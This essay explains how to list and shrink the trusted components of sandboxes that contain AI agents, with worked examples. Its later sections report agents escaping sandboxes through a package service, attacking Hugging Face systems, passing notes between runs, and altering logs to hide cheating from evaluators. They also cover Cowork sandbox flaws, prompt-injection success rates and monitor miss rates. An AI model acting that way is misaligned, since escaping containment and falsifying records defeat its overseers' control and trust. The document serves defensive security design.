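# Minimising the trusted computing base of sandboxed AI systems

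## What a trusted computing base is

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break a stated security policy. Anything outside the TCB can crash, misbehave or fall under an attacker's control without breaking the policy. Engineers developed the idea in the 1970s, when the United States Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same machines, and it has guided the design of secure operating systems ever since.

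The concept of a trusted computing base applies directly to sandboxes for AI. An agent is an AI model together with the program that lets it run commands and use tools, and a sandbox is an environment that limits what those commands can do. The limits come from a containment policy, a written statement of what the sandboxed system must not be able to read, change or reach. A simple policy might let an agent use one working directory and contact one server that supplies software packages, and forbid everything else. To enforce that policy, one program has to check file accesses and another has to filter network traffic. Both run on an operating system, which runs on a processor. A fault in the wrong place in any of these lets the agent do what the policy forbids.

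In this field, a component is trusted if the policy depends on it, and trustworthy if there are good grounds to expect it to work. An old network driver with an undiscovered flaw, running inside the operating system's core, is trusted but not trustworthy. A calculator program that runs inside the sandbox and has been proved correct is trustworthy, but it isn't trusted because the policy doesn't depend on it. Minimising the TCB reduces how much has to be trusted, and testing, inspection and proof are ways to make what remains in it trustworthy.

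Which components belong to the TCB depends on the policy, so the size of a sandbox's TCB can't be determined until the policy is written down. For example, an agent might run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the policy only protects files on the real machine outside, the inner operating system can fail completely without violating the policy, so it is outside the TCB. If the policy also forbids the agent to read the files of a second user inside the same virtual machine, the inner operating system has to keep the agent away from those files, so it is part of the TCB.

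### From the reference monitor to the Orange Book

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents a research plan that a panel drew up for the Air Force. The panel's main concern was a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run any program on a machine that also held secrets. Locked rooms and protected telephone lines kept outsiders away but did nothing to restrain a person already at a terminal. An AI agent that executes commands is in the same position as that user, whether or not it is malicious, because its operator gives it a general-purpose computer and relies on the machine to limit what it can do.

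Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, an abstract mechanism that checks every access by a subject (a user or a running program) to an object (a file, a device, a region of memory, another program) against a table of authorised accesses. He drew the table as a matrix, with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. He set three requirements for any implementation. It must be tamper-proof, since an altered check can't be relied on. It must always be invoked, and if the designers exempt a program from checking, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamper-proof and small. And it must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured", because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. The rule about exemptions already contains the idea of a TCB, the set of things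 on which security depends.

Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. To read or write a device, though, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. Anderson considered testing a poor substitute for analysis. No known "tiger team", a group assigned to break into a system, had yet failed, and a failure would not have shown that the system was secure.

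Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder explained why protection mechanisms should be small. Their principle of economy of mechanism is to keep a design as simple and small as possible. This is good advice for any system, but it matters especially for protection. Users notice ordinary bugs during their work and complain, but they don't notice errors that allow forbidden access, because they don't normally attempt it. Finding those errors requires inspecting the software line by line and examining the hardware, which is only practical when the design is small.

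Two of their other principles apply to sandboxes. Complete mediation extends Anderson's second requirement to start-up, recovery and maintenance, when checks tend to lapse. Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that several users share and all depend on, since each shared part is a possible path between them. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules; a violation shows where a design needs careful review.

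By 1981 several projects had built security kernels, operating-system cores meant to hold all the security-critical code. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, argued that exceptions had undermined this plan. For example, a program that queues files for a printer has to read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest one. Many of these kernels enforced a military rule that forbids a highly classified program to alter less classified files, so the program could not delete those files after printing them. Designers therefore made it a "trusted process", which was allowed to break the rule. Rushby used "trusted computing base" for the kernel and all such processes together, and complained that nobody had a theory of what to prove about the combination.

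His remedy was to imagine each component in its own locked box, connected to the others only by wires that the designer has drawn. For example, a device might encrypt a computer's traffic before it reaches a network. The software on the computer's side, which is too large to verify, sends its data to an encryption unit, which passes the result to the network side. A little addressing information must bypass the encryption unit, so a simple "censor" on that path checks that the traffic looks like legitimate protocol messages. This keeps the amount of data that could be smuggled out acceptably low. The censor is the only software in the design with a security-critical task, and most of the remaining protection comes from the absence of other connections between the components.

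A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on a single processor. It gives each component a compartment indistinguishable from a private machine and provides the permitted channels and no others; the policy itself stays in components such as the censor. Rushby stated the isolation it must achieve in mathematical terms. Let red(s) be the part of the machine's state s that the red compartment can observe, and black(s) the part that the black compartment can observe. If an operation on behalf of red takes the machine from state x to state y, then two equations must hold:

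red(y) = op(red(x))

black(y) = black(x)

Here op is the operation that red's private machine would have performed. The first equation means that red observes exactly what a private machine would have shown it, and the second means that black observes no change. Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation. A verifier checks the kernel against all six conditions as if its permitted channels had been cut, so that any remaining flow between compartments is illicit.

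The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Britain built such a kernel for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. The kernel and its data occupied about 5,000 words of memory. Much of the saving came from supporting only a small, fixed number of compartments and leaving out scheduling, so each compartment ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor. GCOS III did far more, so the two sizes are not directly comparable, but they show how much of an operating system is unnecessary for isolation. *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 1984) later proposed a three-layer TCB with a similar mechanism at the bottom.

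The Department of Defense (1985) gave the term its official definition in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which replaced a first version of August 1983. The phrase is older, as the book's reference list includes a 1979 specification of a trusted computing base by G. H. Nibaldi of the MITRE Corporation. The Department needed a broad term because it wanted to rate commercial systems that had no security kernel, including those whose checking machinery was too big or complex to meet Anderson's third requirement. The TCB is whatever enforces the security policy, even if that is the entire system.

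The Orange Book defines the TCB as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that enforce a security policy. Enforcement depends only on those mechanisms and on administrators entering the right parameters. In a sandbox, these parameters include the list of permitted servers and the directories the agent can see, so even a flawless filter enforces the wrong policy if its list is wrong. Read literally, the definition excludes a device driver that enforces nothing but can overwrite the code that does. The Department closed that gap by requiring builders to construct the TCB so that the elements left out of it "need not be trusted to maintain protection". The driver belongs in the TCB under this rule because protection depends on it not overwriting the enforcement code.

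The ratings ran from D, for systems that met no higher standard, up to A1. For class B3, the second highest, builders had to put significant engineering effort into simplifying the TCB and removing modules that protection did not need. Class A1 required no further protection features, only stronger evidence, chiefly formal specification and verification of the design. The Department of Defense also reinterpreted Anderson's "small enough" to mean simple enough in organisation and complexity for people to analyse. Systems with security added afterwards did poorly because their TCB spread over most of the system and could be judged only by tests, which cannot be exhaustive for something so complex. A sandbox built from an ordinary operating system's access controls has much the same problems from the start.

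### The layers beneath a running agent

When an agent in a virtual machine reads a file, the model first produces text. The agent program interprets part of that text as a command and starts an ordinary program to carry it out. That program can compute with its own memory, but it cannot directly access the disk, the network or another program's memory, because the processor runs it at a low privilege level.

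Saltzer and Schroeder described the simplest form of this arrangement, a single bit inside the processor. While the bit is off, the processor confines the running program to one range of memory addresses and prevents it from changing that range. While the bit is on, the range can be changed. A program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, transfers control to a fixed entry point in the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, which controls memory, processes and devices. The program's own code therefore never runs while the bit is on. The system call, a request from an ordinary program to the kernel, uses this mechanism. The program sets out its request and executes the special instruction. The kernel then checks whether the request is allowed, carries it out if so, and returns control to the program with the bit off.

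Current processors have replaced the single range with page tables, which the kernel maintains to map the addresses a program uses to locations in memory. A program cannot reach a location that its page tables do not map. Current processors also have more privilege levels. Arm's are EL0 for ordinary programs, EL1 for kernels, EL2 for hypervisors and EL3 for the most privileged firmware. Intel and AMD processors have "rings" for programs and kernels and a separate mode for hypervisors.

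A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. The real machine is the host, and the system inside a virtual machine is a guest. The guest's kernel keeps its own page tables, but the processor translates the resulting addresses again through a second-stage page table. This second table determines which physical memory the guest can reach. The hypervisor controls it, and the guest cannot alter it. When the guest's kernel asks its simulated disk for the agent's file, control passes to the host, which fetches the data from real storage. Anderson listed this design, under the name "shared machine", as an alternative to a single secure operating system for everyone, and cited CP-67 and VM/370 as examples. In practice a hypervisor often relies on a complete host kernel and a separate program that imitates devices, so the term "hypervisor" can cover a large amount of code.

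The next layer down is firmware, the code stored on the machine's own chips. It starts the processor and loads the first software, and some of it stays in memory afterwards with higher privilege than any kernel. The lowest layer is the processor, whose circuits carry out every privilege check and address translation described so far. The supervisor, the program that decides which of an agent's requests are allowed and records them, usually runs outside the sandbox as an ordinary program, so it needs a working kernel, firmware and processor of its own.

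### The rule of dependence

A layer that controls a second layer's memory can override whatever the second layer enforces, because the permissions, the code that checks them and the result of each check are all stored in that memory. Anything that can write to it can add a permission or skip the check. Read access alone may be enough to leak a secret file, since the contents can be copied from memory even if every check on the original worked.

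In Saltzer and Schroeder's model, the kernel keeps its table of memory ranges in its own memory, where users' programs cannot reach it, so the hardware that separates users also protects the kernel from them. This protection stops programs running above the kernel, but not a hypervisor beneath it, which controls what the kernel's memory contains. An agent that takes over a guest kernel controls everything in that guest but is still confined by the second-stage page table. If it takes over the hypervisor, it no longer needs flaws in the guest kernel because it can rewrite that kernel at will.

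Careful code in an upper layer therefore cannot make up for a weak layer underneath. A defender can use the same rule by adding a lower kernel, a small program that runs at higher privilege than the ordinary kernel or hypervisor. It still enforces isolation after an attacker has taken over the larger software above it.

A network card or graphics processor that can write anywhere in memory is in effect a layer beneath the kernel, even if a diagram of the system shows it elsewhere. Rushby pointed out that devices with direct memory access use absolute addresses and so bypass the hardware that confines programs. The designers of the British kernel banned such access outright. Modern machines place a translation unit between devices and memory, so that unit and the code that programs it belong to the TCB.

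Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a blog post by a builder of certificate-signing services on cloud hardware, observes that the classical guarantees also assumed an owner who controlled the layer below the boundary. On a rented machine, someone else runs the hypervisor and the firmware. One response is to use confidential VMs, which are virtual machines whose memory the processor protects from the host. They usually come with attestation, which is signed evidence of which software a machine loaded. The rule of dependence still applies with both. In a confidential VM, the processor and its firmware protect the contents of the guest's memory instead of the hypervisor, so the customer depends on the chip's maker for what the cloud company's software used to guarantee.

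### The form of a containment claim

Every claim that a sandbox contains an AI system has a conditional form: if these parts are correct, the policy holds. With C₁ to Cₙ for the statements that each part of the TCB works as specified, and P for the policy, the claim reads:

(C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ) implies P

If someone claims that a sandbox is secure without listing the parts its security depends on, nobody can check the claim by looking at the sandbox, because its truth depends on conditions they haven't stated.

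If a security argument omits part of the trusted computing base, reviewers are likely to leave that part unchecked. Suppose a team carefully examines its hypervisor and host kernel but forgets the small service that copies results out of the virtual machine. The argument looks complete, and reviewers test every assumption it lists, but an agent that can feed the service a malformed file can attack a part nobody examined. Anderson set a good example by stating that the reference monitor depended on reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and correctly working hardware. He added that hardware faults had so far done little harm to security beyond a few isolated incidents. He also wanted compilers certified free of hidden entrances, or their output verified independently. Readers may think his remark about hardware too relaxed for a present-day processor,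 but they can dispute the assumption because he stated it.

If a trusted part is large, nobody can check that it is correct. "If GCOS III is correct, users cannot read each other's files" may well have been true, but it was of no use to the Air Force because nobody could establish that GCOS III was correct. If each part independently has a 95 per cent chance of being free of any flaw that breaks the policy, the chance that all of them are is about 77 per cent for five parts and about 60 per cent for ten. Nobody knows the true figures for real components, and real flaws are not independent. Even so, adding another part on which the policy depends can never make it more likely that all the parts are free of such flaws.

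When barriers are redundant, so that either of two filters is enough to stop an escape, the agent must defeat both, and the design has to assume only that at least one works. Designers easily overrate this benefit, however. If both filters run on the same kernel, the rule of dependence applies, and a single flaw in that kernel can defeat them together, so the design must still assume that the kernel works, no matter how many filters run on it.

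The risk from an unexamined premise also depends on who is looking for its flaws. Unmitigated Risk quotes an argument by Dino Dai Zovi that if AI makes vulnerabilities 10 to 100 times easier to discover and exploit, then excess attack surface, the unneeded part of the trusted code that untrusted code can reach with its inputs, becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. The multiplier is an assumption, and harm may not rise in strict proportion to ease of discovery. Still, it is hard to dispute that excess attack surface becomes more of a liability as flaws get easier to find and exploit. This matters more for an AI sandbox than for most systems, because the AI inside the sandbox may be the one searching for flaws.

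## Listing everything a sandbox has to trust

The parts that a containment claim depends on can be listed in four steps: writing the policy, finding every component that could break it, adding what those components depend on, and adding whoever and whatever can change them. The last two steps repeat until nothing new turns up. This is more reliable than listing the parts from memory, which usually stops at what people think of as security software, such as the hypervisor and the firewall.

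### The four steps

The policy comes first because every later step involves checking whether something could break it. A usable policy names a thing to protect and an action that the agent must not perform on it, so that a reviewer can identify a specific event that would violate it. For example, "The agent must not read any file on the host outside the project folder" is specific enough, while "The agent must be isolated" is too vague. Exceptions should be just as specific, so a policy that lets the agent contact a package server should also specify whether the agent may reach other machines through that server.

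The next step is to ask, for each component, whether the agent could do what the policy forbids if that component were malicious and everything else worked as intended. The question assumes malice rather than ordinary bugs because an attacker who takes over a component can use every permission it holds, including those its normal work doesn't need. For example, a service that compresses log files belongs on the list if it runs with administrator rights, because it could open any file on the machine. To avoid overlooking components, it helps to trace every path by which data can enter or leave the sandbox, including results that a person or program reads later, and ask the same question about everything along each path.

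This test checks components one at a time, so it misses redundant barriers, such as two filters that each block the same forbidden traffic. The list should include them as a pair, with a note that at least one has to work.

The components found so far depend on others. A firewall inside the kernel depends on the kernel, the firmware and the processor. Components can also depend on services outside the layers below them. A filter that permits a server by name relies on the name service that turns names into addresses, and a supervisor that checks who is making a request relies on a login service.

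Finally, anyone who can replace a component's code or settings has as much power over the policy as the component has. The list therefore also includes administrators, update services and the storage that holds a program between runs. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its commands in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the United States government's vulnerability database, records that several versions started this machine without checking the contents of its disk image, so a program running under the user's account could alter the image and gain lasting control inside the machine. Cowork's list should have included the image and everything able to write to it.

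People can disagree about how far this step should go. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports the security company Armadin's finding that an attacker already running code on a Windows host could take control inside Cowork's sandbox and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic replied that this was not a security issue, because the attacker had to be running code on the host already. Anthropic has a good case if the policy only protects the host from the agent, since an attacker on the host already has much of what the sandbox was guarding. But if the policy also limits where the sandbox can send data, any host program that can lift that limit is a trusted component.

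The procedure can be stated compactly. For a property p, such as network isolation, let D(p) be the components that could break p directly. For any component c, let needs(c) be what c depends on and changes(c) the people and programs able to alter it. Then TCB(p) is the smallest set T for which

D(p) ⊆ T, and if c ∈ T, then needs(c) ⊆ T and changes(c) ⊆ T.

A complete list of what a sandbox has to trust would include compilers, the people who maintain them and the factory that made the processor. A practical list has to stop earlier. It should mark where it stops and record everything below that point as an assumption, as Anderson did with hardware.

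### A separate list for each property

The formula gives one set per property because a component can be critical to one part of a policy and irrelevant to another. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, Cowork's agent loop runs directly on the user's computer. The loop handles the conversation and decides what to do next. It also reads and writes files in the folders the user has connected and fetches web pages. A permission system in the host application controls this access. Shell commands and code written by the model run in the virtual machine, which has its own network filter.

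The hypervisor therefore does not stop the agent loop from opening the wrong file, and the host application's permission system does not confine a program running in the virtual machine. Protecting the user's other files from the product as a whole requires both mechanisms, as does controlling the product's network traffic, because web pages arrive through the agent loop while a program's downloads go through the virtual machine.

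Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains that Cowork's agent loop originally ran inside the virtual machine too, and that no process outside had the authority to grant it an exception. Anthropic moved the loop out because any failure to start the virtual machine made the whole product unusable. It judged the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still confined the code that the agent executed. That is fair for code execution, but for the loop's own reading and writing of files, the move added the host application's permission system to the trusted components. A single list covering both code execution and file access would not show this change, because the hypervisor and the host application appear on it both before and after.

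### A coding agent in a container

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a Linux container. The programs in a container share the host's kernel, which gives them separate files and network connections and restricts their view of the rest of the machine. The model runs on a GPU inside the container, so the agent needs no outside model service. The agent works on a project folder that it shares with a developer on the host. It is also allowed to contact one package proxy, a server on another machine that fetches approved software packages from the internet for the agent. A supervisor on the host starts the container, approves or denies the agent's requests for extra access, and sends a record of those requests to a separate storage machine.

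The containment policy has four parts:

- File secrecy: the agent must not read any host file outside the shared folder.
- File integrity: the agent must not change any host file outside the shared folder.
- Network isolation: the agent must not exchange data with any machine except the proxy, and must obtain nothing through the proxy except approved packages.
- Record integrity: the agent must not alter or delete the record of its requests.

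Tracing the paths out of the container, and then adding dependencies and controllers, gives this list:

| Component | Properties that rest on it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel | All four | The Linux distributor; the platform team that installs updates |
| GPU driver, the part inside the kernel | All four | The GPU's manufacturer |
| Processor, device-memory translation unit and firmware | All four | The chip and machine manufacturers |
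| GPU and its own firmware | All four, unless the translation unit confines it | The GPU's manufacturer |
| Container runtime (the program that sets up the container) and its settings | All four | The runtime's developers; the platform team |
| Setting that names the shared folder | All four | The developer, within limits set by the platform team |
| Supervisor | All four | The company's own programmers |
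| Host programs that open files from the shared folder | File secrecy, file integrity, network isolation | The developer, who chooses and runs them |
| Firewall rules | Network isolation | The network team |
| Package proxy, with its machine and credentials | Network isolation | The proxy's vendor; the platform team |
| Storage for the record | Record integrity | The security team |
| Deployment and update services | All four | The platform team; software suppliers |
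| Administrators and the login service that identifies them | All four | The company; the login service's provider |

The package proxy, for example, has to be trusted for network isolation but not for file secrecy. A malicious proxy could carry the agent's messages to any machine on the internet. It could not open the host's files, because it runs on another machine with no access to the host's disk. It could supply a hostile package, but the package would run inside the container with no more rights than the agent already has. If the host installs its own software through the same proxy, however, a malicious proxy can put code on the host, so the proxy also belongs in the other three categories.

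A wrong value in the shared-folder setting could give the agent write access to the whole disk, including the files that hold the kernel, the supervisor and the firewall rules. An agent that can rewrite those files could break every part of the policy, not just its limits on file access. Users often control this setting. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes a version of Claude Desktop in which users attach the folders that an agent can work in and administrators can restrict the choice. A user who attaches an entire home directory changes what the sandbox protects without altering any software.

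The supervisor is on the list for all four properties because it starts the container, and a malicious supervisor could start one with no restrictions. The same is true of most management software, including the control programs of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a framework for running agents on Kubernetes and lists its trust assumptions: the control programs, the kernel and container runtime on each machine, the programs that decide on and relay requests, and the identity provider. The paper reports no measurements of the framework, but readers can question each assumption because it is stated.

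The easiest row to forget is probably the one for host programs that open files from the shared folder. The agent can write anything there, including project settings that an editor or build tool on the host might execute when the developer opens the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of vulnerabilities in Claude Code, its coding agent, in which a project's files could make the program run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. The attacker in those reports was the author of a downloaded project, but the developer's tools would be exposed in the same way to files written by the agent in the example.

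Whether the GPU stays on the list depends on the translation unit. If that unit limits the GPU to memory set aside for its work, a malicious GPU can't reach the rest of the host by itself, although its driver still has to handle hostile replies safely. The driver stays on the list in either case because part of it runs with the kernel's privileges.

The table omits the model, the agent program, the installed packages and the container image. The image is left out because nothing inside it enforces the policy, so an attacker who tampers with it gains no more than control of the agent. Cowork's disk image did have to be trusted, because the Linux system on it enforced some of Cowork's restrictions.

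### Entries that go missing

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), agents in an internal cybersecurity test that July escaped their sandboxes through a flaw in a package service that the sandboxes could contact. They then compromised production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The service played the same role as the package proxy in the worked example, and OpenAI had installed it partly to keep containers from contacting public package servers directly. But a service placed between an agent and the internet is itself connected to the internet, and the agent can use any request it sends to attack the service. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access had not been enough while workloads could reach shared services that offered indirect paths out.

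The same service had already undermined another kind of isolation, though no flaw was involved. In May, agents in separate runs began leaving notes for one another as files on it, using credentials OpenAI had given them for fetching packages. Under a policy that forbade agents to communicate between runs, the service would have belonged on a second list. Reviewers could have seen the problem from its permissions alone, which let agents in different runs write to a place they could all read. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism is meant to limit this kind of shared path.

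If a containment claim assumes that someone will notice an escape and stop it, the table should also include the on-call staff, their instructions and their authority to halt a run. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, and investigators traced it to an evaluation that was using the package service to pass messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, though the signs are easier to read in hindsight. Early in July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took the service offline and added restrictions, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

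After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from the environment and required every workload there to run in a microVM, a virtual machine with its own kernel and very few emulated devices. The new design also aims to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, which in effect treats the software that manages those boundaries as trusted.

A permitted service can let data out even when it has not been compromised. Anthropic learned from an outside report that Cowork's network filter could let a user's files leave through Anthropic's own API, which the filter had to permit for the product to work. Anthropic had thought of its list of permitted addresses as a filter on destinations, but came to regard each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function available at that address. It fixed the problem with a proxy that passes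 only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other client. The check therefore relies on the guest kernel, so by the rule of dependence the fix added a reason that kernel must be trusted.

In the other case, reported by The Hacker News in July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI found that Cowork's Mac version shared the host's entire file system with the agent's virtual machine. Only the guest kernel restricted the agent's access, so a flaw in that kernel let the agent read and write the user's files far outside the connected folder. Accomplish estimated that about 500,000 people running Cowork locally on Macs were affected.

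The Hacker News wrote that Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), this was because the flaw was in Linux rather than in Cowork, and adopting the Linux fix would resolve it. The latest version of Cowork avoids the problem by running the agent in the cloud by default, but people who chose to run it locally remained exposed. The Hacker News also described the problem as patched, which is hard to reconcile with its report that Anthropic issued no fix, unless it meant the new default.

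Anthropic was right about where the flaw was, and a Linux update does remove it. The disagreement is about whether Anthropic should have trusted the guest kernel with the whole disk. In May, Anthropic had written that the virtual machine in Cowork's original design had access to the user's chosen workspace and a settings folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". If the share that Accomplish found was already in place, that statement was true only for ordinary programs in the guest, and only while the guest kernel worked. Anthropic had also said that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel and would survive an agent gaining full control of the guest. So a reader would have expected the user's other files to be safe in that event.

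Accomplish's researchers argued that similar flaws appear regularly in this part of Linux, so each patch protects users only until the next flaw. They recommended sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the wider share read-only. With the first option, the sandbox would no longer have to trust the guest kernel to protect the rest of the user's files. With a read-only share, it would still have to trust the kernel to keep those files secret, because an agent in control of the guest could read everything on the disk that the user can.

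### Whether an AI model belongs on the list

The test of malice applies to the model as it does to any other component. In the worked example, a malicious model could not break the policy, and the container exists to ensure this. Podala Narasimha also holds that "the model is not a security boundary", and assumes that an attacker who gets the agent to read hostile text can control everything it does afterwards. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user and the agent runtime, the program that carries out the model's requests, to a kernel.

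Some designs implicitly put the model back on the list of trusted components. This happens when an operator relies on an instruction such as "never open files outside the project" to control file access. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model enforces such an instruction, and that text the agent reads later can override it. They also tested four widely used open-source agents and found that all four enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text. The program most exposed to hostile input is therefore also trusted to keep files secret.

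Other policies require trust in a model. No container can stop an agent from hiding a security flaw in the code it writes, because sound and sabotaged code pass through the shared folder in the same way. A policy against this relies on the model's good behaviour or on a reviewer able to catch the flaw. It is better to record this policy as a separate property, with its own list of trusted components, than to assume that confidence in the container covers it too.

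Tests of how reliably models behave produce rates. Anthropic reports that attackers who planted hostile instructions got past Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1 per cent of single attempts on an outside benchmark, but in 5 to 6 per cent of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. In an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a hostile prompt into Claude Code, and the model sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 trials of that prompt. The request came from the user, so the model had little reason to find it suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

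A detector is a program, often another AI model, that watches an agent and decides when to restrict it. It has to be trusted if the policy depends on it raising an alarm. Suppose the worked example had a detector that could cut off the package proxy when the agent behaved suspiciously. If the detector failed, the agent would still be limited to approved packages, so the four-part policy would not depend on it. But if the container had full internet access until the detector intervened, network isolation would depend on the detector, and it would belong in the table. A detector that can lift a restriction, for example by approving a command to run outside the sandbox, also belongs there, because a wrong approval can break the policy.

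Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to approve or block commands. Anthropic says the classifier misses about 17 per cent of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting through, at least one of five would succeed about 61 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten about 84 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an agent that learns from being blocked could do better. Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one. Human approval is not obviously better, since users accepted roughly 93 per cent of the permission requests they saw. Many of those requests were no doubt harmless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew.

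Evidence from the Hugging Face incident is more favourable to detectors, though retrospective. OpenAI says the monitor it now runs on its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, a separate model that reviews requests for elevated permissions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI knew by then what it was looking for, and these results don't show how well the monitors would work against an agent trying to avoid them.

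A detector also adds dependencies. OpenAI expects its security, safety and research teams to pause an activity if they receive an alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A policy that relied on this response would depend on those teams as well as on the monitor, and could be broken before they paused the activity. The detector also needs an accurate record of what the agent did. In its investigation, OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an evaluator. The program that collects the detector's evidence and the place that stores it therefore need their own rows in the list, and both need to be out of the agent's reach.

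## Measuring the trusted part and what its size predicts

A list of trusted components gives a host kernel and a small package proxy one row each, although the kernel may contain thousands of times as much code. To compare two designs or decide which component to work on first, a builder needs some measure of how much could go wrong in each component.

### What to count

Most people measure the trusted part by counting its lines of source code, because anyone with the source can do it in minutes. Linux has about 40 million lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Firecracker, Amazon's program for running microVMs, had roughly 50,000 when its developers described it in 2020. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions in privileged mode and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. The microkernel seL4 had about 9,000 lines when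 Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) compared it with Linux in *The Jury Is In*.

These figures don't cover the same things. The Linux figure covers the whole source tree, including drivers and processor support that no single machine uses, and it is unclear from press reports whether it includes comments and blank lines. The seL4 figure is in source lines of code, which by convention exclude both, and it covers a kernel with no file system or network software, which a working system must get from other code. Firecracker's figure omits the Linux kernel underneath it, including KVM, the part of Linux that acts as a hypervisor, so a sandbox with a 50,000-line microVM monitor may depend on millions of lines.

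An agent can only attack code that its inputs reach, so reachable lines are a better measure, but they are harder to count. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, gives a rough idea of the difference in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026). He advises administrators to compare the files each security fix changes with the files used to build their own kernel, and writes that only about 10 per cent of the listed vulnerabilities remain on a "normal" system. The reachable part should be smaller still, since a kernel contains plenty of code that a sandboxed program can't call.

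An update can change which code is reachable. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes a networking component called SMC-D that used to run only on IBM mainframes and that few people had examined. Developers then restructured it, and it now runs on ordinary x86 machines. An AI system built by the security company XBOW found a kernel flaw there that gives full control to a user who already has network-administration rights.

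Another option is to count the different calls the agent can make to the trusted code. Fewer calls mean fewer ways to attack that code, but some calls run far more of it than others. Asking Linux for the time runs very little code. The ioctl call passes a command to whichever driver is responsible, so one entry in the count can stand for hundreds of operations, some with complicated inputs.

Tools can also record which code runs while an agent does its normal work. This helps find features the agent doesn't need, but it underestimates the attack surface, because an attacker can send malformed requests that trigger error-handling code that didn't run during the recording.

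Vulnerability history measures failures directly, but it depends on how hard people looked and what they recorded. A component that nobody has examined has no recorded vulnerabilities. Unmitigated Risk proposes the cruder test of whether one person can characterise a component's TCB in a single sitting. Nobody can compute that, but it is close to what Anderson meant by "small enough".

### From size to the chance of a flaw

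A simple model connects size to risk. Suppose the reachable code contains on average λ flaws that would let the agent break the policy. Divide the code into n small pieces, each with a chance λ/n of containing such a flaw, and suppose that a flaw in one piece has no bearing on the others. The chance that every piece is free of flaws is

(1 − λ/n)ⁿ

which approaches exp(−λ) as the pieces get smaller. If there are d exploitable flaws per line and N reachable lines, then λ = dN. With an illustrative rate of one flaw per 100,000 lines, the results are:

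| Reachable lines | λ | Chance of no exploitable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 500,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

The rate in the table is invented, but it is not obviously pessimistic. Biggs and colleagues cite estimates of 0.5 to 6 faults of all kinds per 1,000 lines. At the lowest estimate, 100,000 lines contain 50 faults, so the table's rate implies that one fault in fifty lets the agent escape.

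Halving a million reachable lines barely improves the chance of having no flaw, which stays below 1 per cent. Going from 100,000 lines to 10,000 raises it from 37 to 90 per cent. A trimmed general-purpose kernel probably still has a flaw that an agent could use, although there are fewer to find.

The assumption of independence fails because programmers repeat mistakes and copy one another's code, so one flaw is often a sign of others like it. The assumption of uniform density fails too. Kroah-Hartman, in *LLMs and the kernel security process*, reports that the networking part of Linux is "taking the brunt" of the security reports now produced with language models. Phoronix, a Linux news site quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, finds that the flaws are often in old or obscure drivers. The model can allow for different densities by adding up the parts,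 λ = d₁N₁ + d₂N₂ + …, but this requires estimating each d, and reports of flaws partly reflect where people have been searching.

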